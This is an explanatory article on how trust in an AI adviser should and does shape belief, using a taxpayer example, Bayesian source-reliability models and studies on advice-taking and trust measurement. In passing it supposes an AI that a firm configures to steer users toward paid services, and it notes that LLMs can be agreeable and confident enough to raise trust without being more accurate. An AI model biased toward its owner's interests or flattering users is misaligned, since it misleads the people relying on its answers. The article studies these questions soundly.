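# How trust in an AI affects belief in what it says

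## What do trust, credence and reliance mean here?

Trust in an AI, as far as it affects belief, is a person's estimate of how likely the system is to be right and honest about the matter at hand. It has become a practical subject because of large language models (LLMs), AIs trained on text that answer in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. People ask them whether something is true and get an answer, usually with reasons. Decades before LLMs, psychologists and philosophers were asking similar questions about human advisers, namely how much their answers should change a person's mind and how much they actually do.

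A taxpayer filed her return late and has since found a mistake in it. She is 30% sure that she can amend it without a penalty. She asks an AI, which says yes and explains that the penalty depends on the original filing date, which an amendment doesn't change. (This rule is invented.) She now thinks it more likely than not that she can amend the return without a penalty. What made her more confident?

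She may have believed the answer because of the reasons the AI gave. She can check whether the explanation is consistent and whether it fits the letter she had from the tax office. Who wrote the explanation hardly matters for this, since she could check the same two sentences just as well on an unsigned scrap of paper. Or she may have believed the answer because it came from the AI. If the AI usually gets questions like hers right, a bare "yes" is some evidence, as an accountant's nod would be.

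In practice the two routes overlap. The AI's reason is itself a claim about tax law, and if she can't look the rule up, she has to take the AI's word for it. Her assessment of the argument then depends partly on how much she trusts the AI.

### The terms

The taxpayer's 30% is a *credence*, which is how likely she thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%. Using numbers lets us describe small changes in belief and use the rules of probability to calculate how much a given amount of trust should change her initial credence.

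Her *adviser* is whoever or whatever makes the claim she is judging, here the AI. *Source reliability* is how closely the adviser's statements match the truth, and *trust* is her estimate of it, which may be too high or too low. Source reliability has two parts, *expertise* (being able to give the right answer) and *honesty* (intending to give it). An AI whose training text predates the current tax rules lacks expertise on her question, however well it does on others. An AI that a tax-preparation firm has set up to steer people into paid amendments may have the expertise but lack honesty. (Intending, as used here, need not imply an inner life. A system lacks honesty if it aims at something other than the right answer.) The difference matters to her because a dishonest adviser's errors tend to favour somebody's interests, while an honest but ignorant adviser's errors need not.

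*Reliance* means adopting the AI's advice, moving towards it or acting on it. It often goes along with trust, but either can occur without the other. She trusts the AI without relying on it if she puts its chance of being right at 95% but still rings the tax office before doing anything, because she could not afford the penalty if it were wrong. She might also rely on the AI without trusting it. Suppose the deadline for amendments is midnight and the office has closed. She may file on the AI's say-so while thinking it little better than a coin toss, since she has nothing else to go on.

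*Calibrated reliance* means relying on an adviser as much as its accuracy warrants. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. Neither is quite the same as being too ready or too slow to accept advice in general. Suppose an AI answers ten tax questions and gets eight right. One user accepts the eight right answers and rejects the two wrong ones. Another also accepts eight answers, but he rejects two right ones and accepts both wrong ones. The two users accept advice equally often, but they differ in *discrimination*, the ability to tell an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones.

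Philosophers usually mean something richer by trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them, and argued that trust is reliance on their good will. After somebody has poisoned food at the local shop, shoppers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can then rely on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards without trusting him. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Much of the later literature has kept "betrayed" and dropped "let down", which *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes. Philosophers also use reliance more broadly, to include relying on the weather or a chair, which are examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's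 *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

On Baier's account, a person can trust an AI only if it can have good will toward her, and it is far from obvious that an AI can. Treating trust as an estimate leaves that question open. It also ignores a difference in motive that matters to Baier, since an adviser that tells the truth only for fear of inspectors can score as high as one that wishes the taxpayer well. Ignoring this difference seems right when the taxpayer is deciding what to believe about penalties, because motives matter there only so far as they affect the answer. Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. The taxpayer's estimate likewise concerns a particular AI on a particular matter, so she might trust it with arithmetic but not with tax law.

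### First answer, advice, final answer

Much of the psychology of advice rests on one experimental design, the *judge-adviser system*. A participant, the judge, gives a first answer to a question. The experimenter then shows her an adviser's answer, and she gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first. With numerical questions the usual score is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

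weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge estimates that two cities are 400 km apart, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 430 km, the judge has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it would give a weight of 1. This weight measures reliance, which can differ from trust, because a stubborn judge who thinks highly of the adviser and a compliant judge who doesn't could both have a weight of 0.3.

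*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020, most of them laboratory experiments. In the typical behavioural study it describes, participants answer quantitative questions and see the opinions of anonymous peers, whether they want them or not. Participants decide within minutes and have no past or future relationship with their advisers.

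This task is unlike most everyday requests for advice, but it helps isolate the effect of who is speaking. A bare number contains no argument, so the judge has little to go on except how far it lies from her own guess and what she knows about the adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose description suggested high quality. No other feature that the analysis examined made a unique contribution to the overall weight. Still, the gap between low-quality and high-quality descriptions was only 16 percentage points. Whether 32% is too far to move towards a poor adviser depends on how poor the adviser really is, since even a mediocre second guess can carry some information.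 Researchers often use equal weighting, a score of 0.5, as their benchmark, which makes sense if judge and adviser are about equally good.

### When people look at the reasons

Research on advice that comes with reasons is older. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites Hovland and Weiss (1951) as part of the evidence that a message persuades more when its source seems credible. But by the 1980s, some experiments had found expert sources more persuasive, others had found no effect, and a few had found them less persuasive.

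The social psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that people want to hold correct attitudes but vary in how much work they are willing or able to put into a given message. Someone with both the motivation and the ability to examine the arguments takes the "central route" and judges the message on its merits. Someone who lacks either takes the "peripheral route" and judges it by a cue, such as the source's expertise, the number of arguments or how pleasant the speaker is. In their example, the Secretary of the Treasury proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own return under the new rules, while another favours the plan because he finds the Secretary credible.

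Petty and Cacioppo treat these as the ends of a continuum: the less people scrutinize the arguments, the more cues influence them. They also expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better. A source can serve as a cue, but it can also affect how closely people examine the arguments.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the idea in an earlier experiment, reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played recordings to 145 students at the University of Missouri, all arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half of the students heard eight strong arguments, with statistics and data, and half heard eight weak ones that relied more on quotation and anecdote. The experimenters also varied the *source label*, a statement of who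 or what wrote a message, which can be changed without changing the message. They told some students that the recording drew on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, and others that a class at a local high school had prepared it. They also led some students to believe that the exam might be introduced the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it was ten years off.

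The students' agreement, on a standardised scale with 0 as the average, came out like this:

| | Commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The quality of the arguments influenced students when the exam might affect them, and the label influenced them when it could not. In each case, the other factor made no significant difference. This pattern fits the theory well, but the evidence about sources is weak because the interaction between relevance and expertise only just reached statistical significance. Only two groups differed clearly from the 18 students who heard no message, and both had heard strong arguments about next year's exam. Among students who thought the change was ten years away, the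 label produced a difference between groups, but no group differed reliably from the students who heard no message.

A smaller result from the same experiment is directly relevant to the taxpayer. Petty and colleagues asked the students to rate how qualified the author seemed, from 1 to 11. The commission's label raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, and strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. So the students judged the author more by the arguments than by the credentials.

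The taxpayer has every motive to get the answer right, since it is her money, but she may well be unable to check an explanation of tax law. Petty and Cacioppo expected people in that position to fall back on cues like source credibility, however much they care. People who ask an AI a question are probably often in that position, because they tend to ask about what they don't know. But the theory is about attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues. Applying it to beliefs takes a further step, because whether a penalty applies is a different kind of question from whether an exam is a good idea.

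### From forecasts to conversations

Machines are a new kind of speaker, and early findings on how people treat their advice seemed to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to tie their incentives to the future predictions of either a statistical algorithm or a human. They found that participants who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

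Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The experiments involved estimates about a visual stimulus and forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, which reduced their accuracy.

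Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation may be less opposed than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the algorithm perform, including its errors, while appreciation depended on where people thought the advice came from. Both results could hold for the same person if she trusted an algorithm highly at first and much less after seeing it make an error.

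The participants could not argue with the algorithm in either case, but the taxpayer can ask the AI whether the rule still holds if she owes nothing, and get an answer fitted to her case. Jones and colleagues point out in their review of this work that earlier studies mostly limited advice to numbers, binary choices or fixed explanations, and that an open conversation carries far more information, which might help or mislead. It might improve her calibration by showing her more of what the adviser can and cannot do, for example when a second answer contradicts the first. It might also worsen her calibration through rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. LLMs tend to be agreeable, sound confident and mimic human warmth, any of which could raise her trust without the answers being any better.

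She is also likely to come back, so her trust can draw on a record of past answers. People rely more on human advisers who have proved accurate. Jones and colleagues, who went on to test whether the same holds for LLMs, note that people sometimes do this without being told the right answers, for example when an adviser's guesses are much worse than their own. Noticing that gap presumably requires some knowledge of the subject, and the taxpayer knows nothing about late amendments.

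## How can trust in an AI be written as a probability?

The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988) wrote in *Can we trust trust* that to trust someone is to think it likely enough that he will do something beneficial, or at least not harmful, for us to consider cooperating with him. This definition combines a probability with a threshold. For someone asking a question, the beneficial act is a true answer, so her trust in the adviser is the probability she assigns to getting one. The threshold is how high that probability must be for her to rely on the answer, and it depends on what she stands to lose. This is why the taxpayer could put the AI's chance of being right at 95% and still call the tax office.

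### From trust to belief

Once trust is a number, the rules of probability determine how far a listener's credence should move when the AI says "yes". The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann proposed a simple model for this in 2003, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the model, an adviser is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and says "yes" with probability *q*, whatever the facts. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, and her trust, *t*, is the probability that the adviser is reliable.

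If the claim is true, she will hear "yes" from a reliable adviser, and also from an unreliable one whose coin happens to land on "yes". If the claim is false, only an unreliable adviser can say "yes". So:

chance of "yes" if the claim is true = t + (1 − t)q

chance of "yes" if the claim is false = (1 − t)q

Her new credence follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Out of all the cases in which she would hear "yes", it is the share in which the claim is true. If *h* is the credence she started with,

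new credence = h[t + (1 − t)q] / (h[t + (1 − t)q] + (1 − h)(1 − t)q)

The taxpayer starts at h = 0.30. Suppose q is 0.5, her trust in the AI is 0.8, and 300 of 1,000 taxpayers in her position can amend their returns without a penalty. The AI would say "yes" to 270 of those 300 (90%) and to 70 of the other 700 (10%). Of the 340 who hear "yes", 270 can amend without a penalty, so her credence should rise from 30% to 79%. If her trust were only 0.4, 210 of the 300 and 210 of the other 700 would hear "yes", so her credence should rise to 50%.

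The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The AI's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9 when trust is 0.8 and about 2.3 when trust is 0.4. When trust is 0, the ratio is 1, so the "yes" does not change her credence.

In this model, t is lower than the adviser's accuracy because an adviser who tosses a coin still gets half of yes-or-no questions right. With q at 0.5, a trust of 0.8 means a 90% chance of a right answer, and a trust of 0.4 means 70%. If the taxpayer has heard that the AI gets 80% of these questions right, she should set t at 0.6, and a "yes" should bring her belief to 63%.

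The value of q also matters. Suppose the AI tends to say what users seem to hope for, so that when it is unreliable it says "yes" nine times out of ten. With trust at 0.8, its "yes" now raises her belief to only 70%. Its "no" would lower her belief to 1%, because such an AI would hardly ever say "no" when unreliable.

All of this concerns a bare "yes". Whether her trust should still count after she has understood the AI's explanation is a separate question.

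### Why an unlikely answer lowers trust

The same "yes" should also change what she thinks of the AI. Of the 340 people who hear "yes" when trust is 0.8, 240 hear it from a reliable AI (80% of the 300 for whom it is true). The remaining 100 hear it from an unreliable one. Her trust should therefore fall from 0.80 to 240/340, or about 0.71. In general,

new trust = ht / (ht + (1 − t)q)

| Trust before | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | New credence | Trust after |
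|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

She thought a reliable AI had a 30% chance (h) of saying "yes" to her question and a coin-tosser had a 50% chance (q), so hearing "yes" made it a little more likely that she was dealing with a coin-tosser. If she had been 70% sure at the start that the answer was yes, hearing "yes" would have raised her trust to 85%. Trust rises when h is greater than q and falls when h is smaller.

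The calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, because the person using it doesn't know that yet. If someone is only 5% sure of a true claim, trusts the AI at 0.8, and is told by the AI that the claim is true, his credence should rise to 32%, but his trust should drop to 0.29. Given what he knows, he now has good reason to believe the AI less next time, even though it was right. Collins and colleagues suggest that something like this contributes to political polarization, since people who trust others less for saying unexpected things will discount opposing views.

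To test whether people's trust moves in this way, Collins and colleagues gave 131 participants short descriptions of human sources, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants rated each source's reliability from 0 to 10. They then read that the source had made an expected claim (that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink) or an unexpected one (that one of the best remedies is valium), and rated the source again. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. Participants didn't know that the unexpected claims were false. People in a companion experiment rated those claims about 3 out of 10 for convincingness, so they found them unlikely but not impossible.

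The fall was less clear when Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points, but unexpected ones lowered them by 0.20, which is too small and uncertain to distinguish from no change, possibly because the unexpected claims surprised this population less. Workers in the companion experiment gave them 4.3 out of 10, and the model predicts that less surprising claims reduce trust less.

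Collins and colleagues ran another experiment, with 416 workers, that didn't mention reliability. In one item, workers imagined overhearing the nurse recommend either fluids or valium to someone else, and later hearing him say that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. The other items had the same structure. Workers who first read an expected claim rated the later one 0.64 points more convincing, on a 0-to-10 scale, than those who first read an unexpected one. They seem to have assessed the speaker without being asked. Workers who read only the later claim gave ratings in between, but the data didn't show whether expected claims had made the speaker more convincing or only unexpected ones had made him less so.

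One result doesn't fit the Bovens and Hartmann model. In that model, even the least reliable adviser's answer at worst carries no information, so a "yes" can never lower the listener's credence. Participants rated claims before and after learning who had made them. Unreliable sources lowered the ratings by 0.72 points among 99 participants in the original experiment and by 1.73 points among 79 in the replication, while reliable sources raised them by 1.84 and 2.23 points. Collins and colleagues take this as support for a rival model by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be wrong more often than right. If the taxpayer thought an AI got only 30% of such questions right, its "yes" should lower her credence from 30% to 16%.

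The drop can be read in other ways. Participants may have given some credit at first to whoever wrote the unsigned claim in the questionnaire, then withdrawn it on learning that he was a drug addict. The sources also differed in why they were unreliable. In an earlier conference paper of the same title, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) list among them an oven salesperson on commission, who has a reason to mislead, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who has none. An average over both kinds of source can't show whether people turn against ignorant sources or only against self-interested ones.

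### Expertise, honesty and bias

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, objected to definitions like Gambetta's on similar grounds. They imagine a father who is anxious about the boy accompanying his daughter. He asks his son about the boy's education, character and morals, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her. They accept that such beliefs produce an estimate of risk, but argue that you can't tell from the estimate alone where it came from or what to do about it. Doubts about competence, for example, call for different precautions than doubts about willingness. If the taxpayer doubts the AI's expertise, she can paste the current rules into the conversation. If she suspects that its owner has set it up to sell her something, she should ask a different AI.

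Harris, Hahn and colleagues separate expertise from honesty in a model that Young and de‐Wit (2025) summarize in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*. The model assumes that experts have accurate beliefs and non-experts have random ones, and that honest sources say what they believe and dishonest ones say the opposite. A dishonest expert is therefore misleading, but a dishonest non-expert is only uninformative, because the opposite of a random belief is also random.

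People don't seem to see it quite that way. For a simulation of election campaigns, Madsen and Pilditch (2018), in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, used probabilities that earlier research had drawn from US voters. These are the chances that each kind of source would endorse a claim, with the likelihood ratios that follow from them:

| | Honest expert | Honest non-expert | Dishonest expert | Dishonest non-expert |
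|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Claim is false | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

By these figures, an endorsement from a dishonest non-expert is stronger evidence against a claim than one from a dishonest expert. Perhaps the voters treated ignorance as another reason to distrust a liar instead of asking whether he knew enough to mislead them on purpose. They also expected an honest expert to endorse a false claim 22% of the time, so even an endorsement from a source they fully trusted would raise the taxpayer's belief in the claim only from 30% to 61%.

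In practice she is unsure which column the AI belongs in, and she has to weight the columns by how probable she finds each one. Suppose she judges expertise and honesty separately, and being unsure of one doesn't affect the other. If she gives the AI a 90% chance of expertise and a 50% chance of honesty, its "yes" should take her to 36%. If she gives it 50% for expertise and 90% for honesty, the "yes" should take her to 44%. The average of the two ratings is 0.7 in both cases, so anyone who recorded only the average would miss the difference. (The figures come from voters thinking about politics, and people may expect different things of an AI.)

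A source that always says the opposite of what it believes is also an odd sort of liar. Young and de‐Wit give the example of a politician who has defended a series of his own party's disastrous policies. Suppose you have concluded that he is unreliable or dishonest, and an interviewer asks him about a party policy that you know has worked. You would expect him to praise it, because it is his party's. On the models described so far, however, you should expect him to get this one wrong too, and so to criticize it.

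Young and de‐Wit's model includes the direction of a source's bias. If a source is impartial, it tells the truth when it is an expert and answers at random when it isn't. A biased source endorses claims that suit its side and rejects claims that don't, regardless of the facts. The listener may be unsure how biased the source is, which way it leans and how much it knows.

A taxpayer might ask an AI whether she can amend her return without a penalty, knowing that a tax-preparation firm set it up to sell paid amendments and that a "yes" suits the firm. She gives the AI a 90% chance of expertise and a 50% chance of being biased. In this model, a "yes" should raise her credence that she can amend without a penalty from 30% to only 44%, whereas a "yes" from an AI she knew to be impartial would raise it to 89%. A "no" from either AI should lower it to 2%, because a biased AI would never say "no",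 so that answer rules out bias.

Bovens and Hartmann's q can express a leaning towards "yes", but a fixed q gives the same leaning on every question. The firm's AI would lean towards "yes" if she asked whether to amend and towards "no" if she asked whether she could do it just as well herself. Young and de‐Wit's model can represent this change because the direction of the leaning depends on how the claim bears on the source's interests.

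Young and de‐Wit tested the model on 145 British participants, who read dialogues set in an imaginary democracy. In the dialogues, James told Anne what someone had said about a new government policy that she knew nothing about. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and usually supported the government, usually supported the opposition or was neutral. Participants first rated each source's leaning, bias and expertise, then judged how confident Anne should be that the policy would benefit the country. Young and de‐Wit fed the source ratings into the model without adjusting anything to improve the fit.

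As the model predicted, participants found a source more convincing when it spoke against its own side than when it spoke for it. The predictions accounted for 95% of the variation between the average answers in the twelve conditions, but only a little over a third of the variation in individual answers, where the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.61. The model also underestimated the effect of expertise and overestimated the effect of neutrality.

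### A record of right and wrong answers

Even if the taxpayer knew exactly how the AI was biased, a single probability would not show how much experience it was based on. Suppose she has checked ten of the AI's answers to yes-or-no tax questions and found eight right. Before checking, she thought every level of accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the AI's true accuracy is *r*, the chance of getting eight right and two wrong is proportional to r⁸(1 − r)². Weighting each possible accuracy by this chance gives a curve called a *Beta distribution*, in this case Beta(9,3).

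Someone with no experience of the AI starts at Beta(1,1), then adds one to the first number for each right answer and one to the second for each wrong answer. The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), so at Beta(9,3) she should put the AI's chance of getting the next such question right at 9/12, or 0.75. This is her trust in the everyday sense of expected accuracy, before any correction for lucky guesses.

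Her accountant has checked 118 of the AI's answers and found 89 right. His distribution is Beta(90,30), which also has a mean of 0.75. If they start with the same credence in a claim, the AI's "yes" should move them equally far, for example from 30% to 56%. But another mistake should lower her trust more than his. After one more wrong answer, her distribution becomes Beta(9,4), with a mean of 0.69, and his becomes Beta(90,31), with a mean of 0.74.

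They should also react differently to an unlikely claim that neither of them can check. If both think it 30% likely and the AI says it is true, her trust should fall from 0.750 to about 0.736, and his to about 0.748. A surprising answer therefore changes trust less when the record is longer. Using a distribution also avoids a harsh result of the Bovens and Hartmann model, in which reliable advisers never err, so a single proven mistake should reduce trust to zero.

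Counting answers like this only makes sense if the AI has the same chance of being right on every question and the AI itself stays the same. Eight right answers about filing dates are weak evidence that it will be right about foreign income. If the company behind the AI replaces the underlying model, the old counts may no longer apply. The taxpayer also has to find out which answers were right, and people who ask an AI for information often never do.

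### How well do people fit the models?

Most of this research uses human sources. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) included an AI in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, but only as an editor. They recruited 308 full-time workers in the UK, US and Canada and analysed the answers of 232. Each participant read four email exchanges in an imaginary London marketing agency, in which one employee asked another for advice. The advice came from a reliable or an unreliable colleague and rested on a strong or a weak argument. For half of the participants, the sender's sign-off included the words "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People wrote all the emails, with no text from an LLM. Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee who had asked for advice was to follow it.

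A reliable sender raised the estimates by about 21 points more than an unreliable one, and a strong argument raised them by about 19 points more than a weak one. The note about ChatGPT lowered them by about 7 points. Karabelnicoff and Madsen found no sign that the note made participants pay more or less attention to the sender's reliability or to the argument. This is slightly puzzling on a Bayesian view, because if the note had only made the sender seem less reliable, it should have lowered the estimates more for a reliable sender than for an unreliable one.

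The note's apparently weak effect can't be compared evenly with the others, because the note was three words in brackets, while the senders and arguments were near the extremes of reliability and quality. Karabelnicoff and Madsen had piloted their descriptions of senders and arguments with 70 people and kept them only if the good versions averaged above 70 out of 100 and the bad ones below 30.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen also used the pilot ratings to calculate what a Bayesian reader would conclude. The predictions fitted well, with an R² (the share of variation in the answers that the predictions account for) of about 0.86 both with and without the note. This is little evidence that the model explains the note's effect, because its formula has no term for the note. A regression would fit just as well if every answer dropped by 7 points. They also don't make clear whether they compared the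 predictions with individual answers or with averages. In Young and de‐Wit's study, the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in individual answers but nearly all of the variation in averages.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen asked what another employee would do, and Young and de‐Wit asked what Anne ought to think. People may have a good idea of how a sensible person weighs sources but not weigh them that way in their own choices. The 7-point drop might reflect how participants expected an office worker to view ChatGPT rather than how they viewed it themselves.

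*Disinformation elicits learning biases*, published in the journal eLife, describes two experiments in which people made their own choices for a bonus. In the main experiment, 204 participants repeatedly picked one of two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. After each choice, one of three computer-programmed "agents" reported whether they had won, but they never saw the actual result. One agent always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one did so half of the time. Before the task began, the experimenters told participants how often each agent told the truth and quizzed them on these figures.

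In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, the always-truthful agent deserved a trust of 1, the 75% truthful agent 0.5 and the half-truthful agent 0, so the half-truthful agent's reports should have had no influence. Participants learned more from more truthful agents, but they were still more likely to stay with a machine after the half-truthful agent reported a win than after it reported a loss. Its reports had about half the influence of the 75% truthful agent's and about a sixth of the always-truthful agent's, and learning from them made participants' choices worse. Participants also learned more from the always-truthful agent than a Bayesian would have, especially when the half-truthful agent had reported just before it.

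For 71% of participants, a simpler non-Bayesian learning rule fitted their choices better than the Bayesian model that used the stated figures. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers changed the Bayesian model to allow for participants' own, mistaken views of how truthful the agents were. So people may update roughly as Bayes' rule requires but start from the wrong level of trust, even when they know the right one.

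The slot-machine players gave some credit to an uninformative source, whereas the participants studied by Collins and colleagues may have made the opposite error, treating an unreliable source's support for a claim as evidence against it. Nobody told the players that an agent who lies half the time is uninformative, and they may not have worked it out. They also had to keep track of three pairs of machines and three agents, with two seconds for each choice. In the other experiment, 104 participants dealt with one pair of machines at a time, and the half-truthful agent had no detectable influence on them.

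## How is trust in an AI measured?

Researchers measure trust in an AI either by asking people how likely they think it is to be right or by inferring this from how they use its advice. The two methods can disagree. On a questionnaire, the slot-machine players would presumably have rated the half-truthful agent as no better than a coin toss, but they still gave its reports some weight when making their choices.

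### Asking people

Most experiments include participant ratings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In 20 of them, participants rated something, such as their trust in the AI, its usefulness or their confidence in their own answers. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) lists six things covered by Trust in Automation, a common questionnaire: how reliable and competent the system seems, how predictable it is, how familiar the user is with it, what its developers intend, how readily the user trusts in general, and how much they trust automation overall.

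This breadth is useful if the taxpayer doubts the firm behind the AI more than she doubts the AI's knowledge of tax law, because separate questions about competence and intentions can show that difference. But a total score mixes her opinion of this AI with her familiarity with it and her general readiness to trust. It also has no natural unit, so a researcher can't tell from a score of 5 out of 7 how far a "yes" should move the taxpayer's credence, or whether she overrates an AI that gets 80% of such questions right.

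A researcher can avoid this problem by asking the taxpayer for the probability that the AI's answer to each question is right. If she keeps saying 90% and the AI is right 70% of the time, she overrates it by 20 percentage points. To discourage careless answers, the researcher can reduce her bonus by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. If she thinks the probability is 0.8, saying so costs her 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), while saying 1 would cost her 0.20 and saying 0.5 would cost her 0.25.

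What a trust rating measures depends on how the question is worded. Some researchers ask about a single answer and others about the AI's general ability. Srinivasan and Thomason took the general approach, asking participants after each of 30 problems how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10. A rating of 7 doesn't necessarily mean the participant thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right, because someone who already knows the subject well might expect little help even from an AI that is right 95% of the time.

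### Switching after a disagreement

Researchers can measure trust by observing whether people change their answers, instead of asking them how much they trust the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Some researchers report the *agreement fraction*, the share of final answers that match the AI's, but this includes answers that participants would have given anyway. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's answer. If a user agrees with the AI from the start on 70 out of 100 questions and switches to its answer on 6 of the other 30, her agreement fraction is 76% but her switch fraction is 20%.

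A single switch shows fairly little about how much someone trusts an AI. Suppose the taxpayer is 70% sure that she can't amend her return without a penalty, and the AI says that she can. If she follows Bayes' rule and thinks the AI errs equally often in both directions, she will switch only if she thinks it is more than 70% accurate. Her switch doesn't show how much more. Had she been only 55% sure, an AI she thought 60% accurate would have been enough to change her answer. A low switch fraction may therefore mean that people distrust the AI or that they are sure of their own answers.

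### What the weight of advice measures

With numerical questions, researchers can also see how far people move, using the weight of advice. Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. This looks like a direct measure of trust in the adviser, but it also depends on how much she trusts herself. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a standard model in which a person combines her own estimate with the advice according to how precise she thinks each one is. If she takes the two errors to be independent, the model implies that

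weight of advice = her own error variance / (her own error variance + the adviser's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared error she expects. If she expects both her own guess and the adviser's to be off by about 20, she should give the advice a weight of 0.5. She should give it the same weight if she expects both to be off by about 2, although she then trusts the adviser far more. If she expects to be off by about 20 herself and the adviser by about 10, the weight should be 400/500, or 0.8.

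*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the weight of advice captures only relative trust. In the study, 89 participants saw displays of blue and orange pixels and estimated the proportions of the two colours. They then saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and learned the true answer. A computer program (not an LLM) generated the recommendations at random around the true answer. The recommendations were accurate in the first phase, much less accurate in the second and accurate again in the third. The errors below are in percentage points.

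| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Less accurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

Between the first and third phases, the weight fell from 0.57 to 0.46, although the recommendations were equally good. The weight alone doesn't show whether participants had lost trust in the machine or gained trust in themselves, and their own first estimates had improved a little. Because their second estimates had got worse, Love and colleagues argue that trust in the machine had fallen by more than this improvement justified. The formula above supports their argument. If participants' errors followed a bell curve and were independent of the machine's, the best weight was about 0.95 in the first phase and 0.94 in the third. In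 the second phase it was about 0.29, close to the 0.32 that participants gave. So participants relied on the machine too little when its recommendations were good and about the right amount when they were poor, though they had to learn the quality of the recommendations from experience.

Love and colleagues also asked whether the weight people gave the advice changed with its distance from their first estimate. People who doubt the machine when its answer surprises them should move a smaller share of the way towards distant advice, and people who doubt themselves should move a larger share. Simple averagers move the same share whatever the distance. Simple averaging best described 36 of the 89 participants in both accurate phases and 77 in at least one. Only four fitted self-doubt in both phases, and nobody fitted doubt of the machine in both.

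This seems to conflict with Collins and colleagues' finding that unexpected claims lower trust. But participants in the pixel task saw the right answer after every estimate, and a surprising answer should matter less the longer they have been able to check the machine's accuracy. Even the first recommendation of the less accurate phase, which came before participants had seen any sign that accuracy had dropped, lowered the average weight only from 0.59 to 0.50, and the statistical evidence for that drop was weak.

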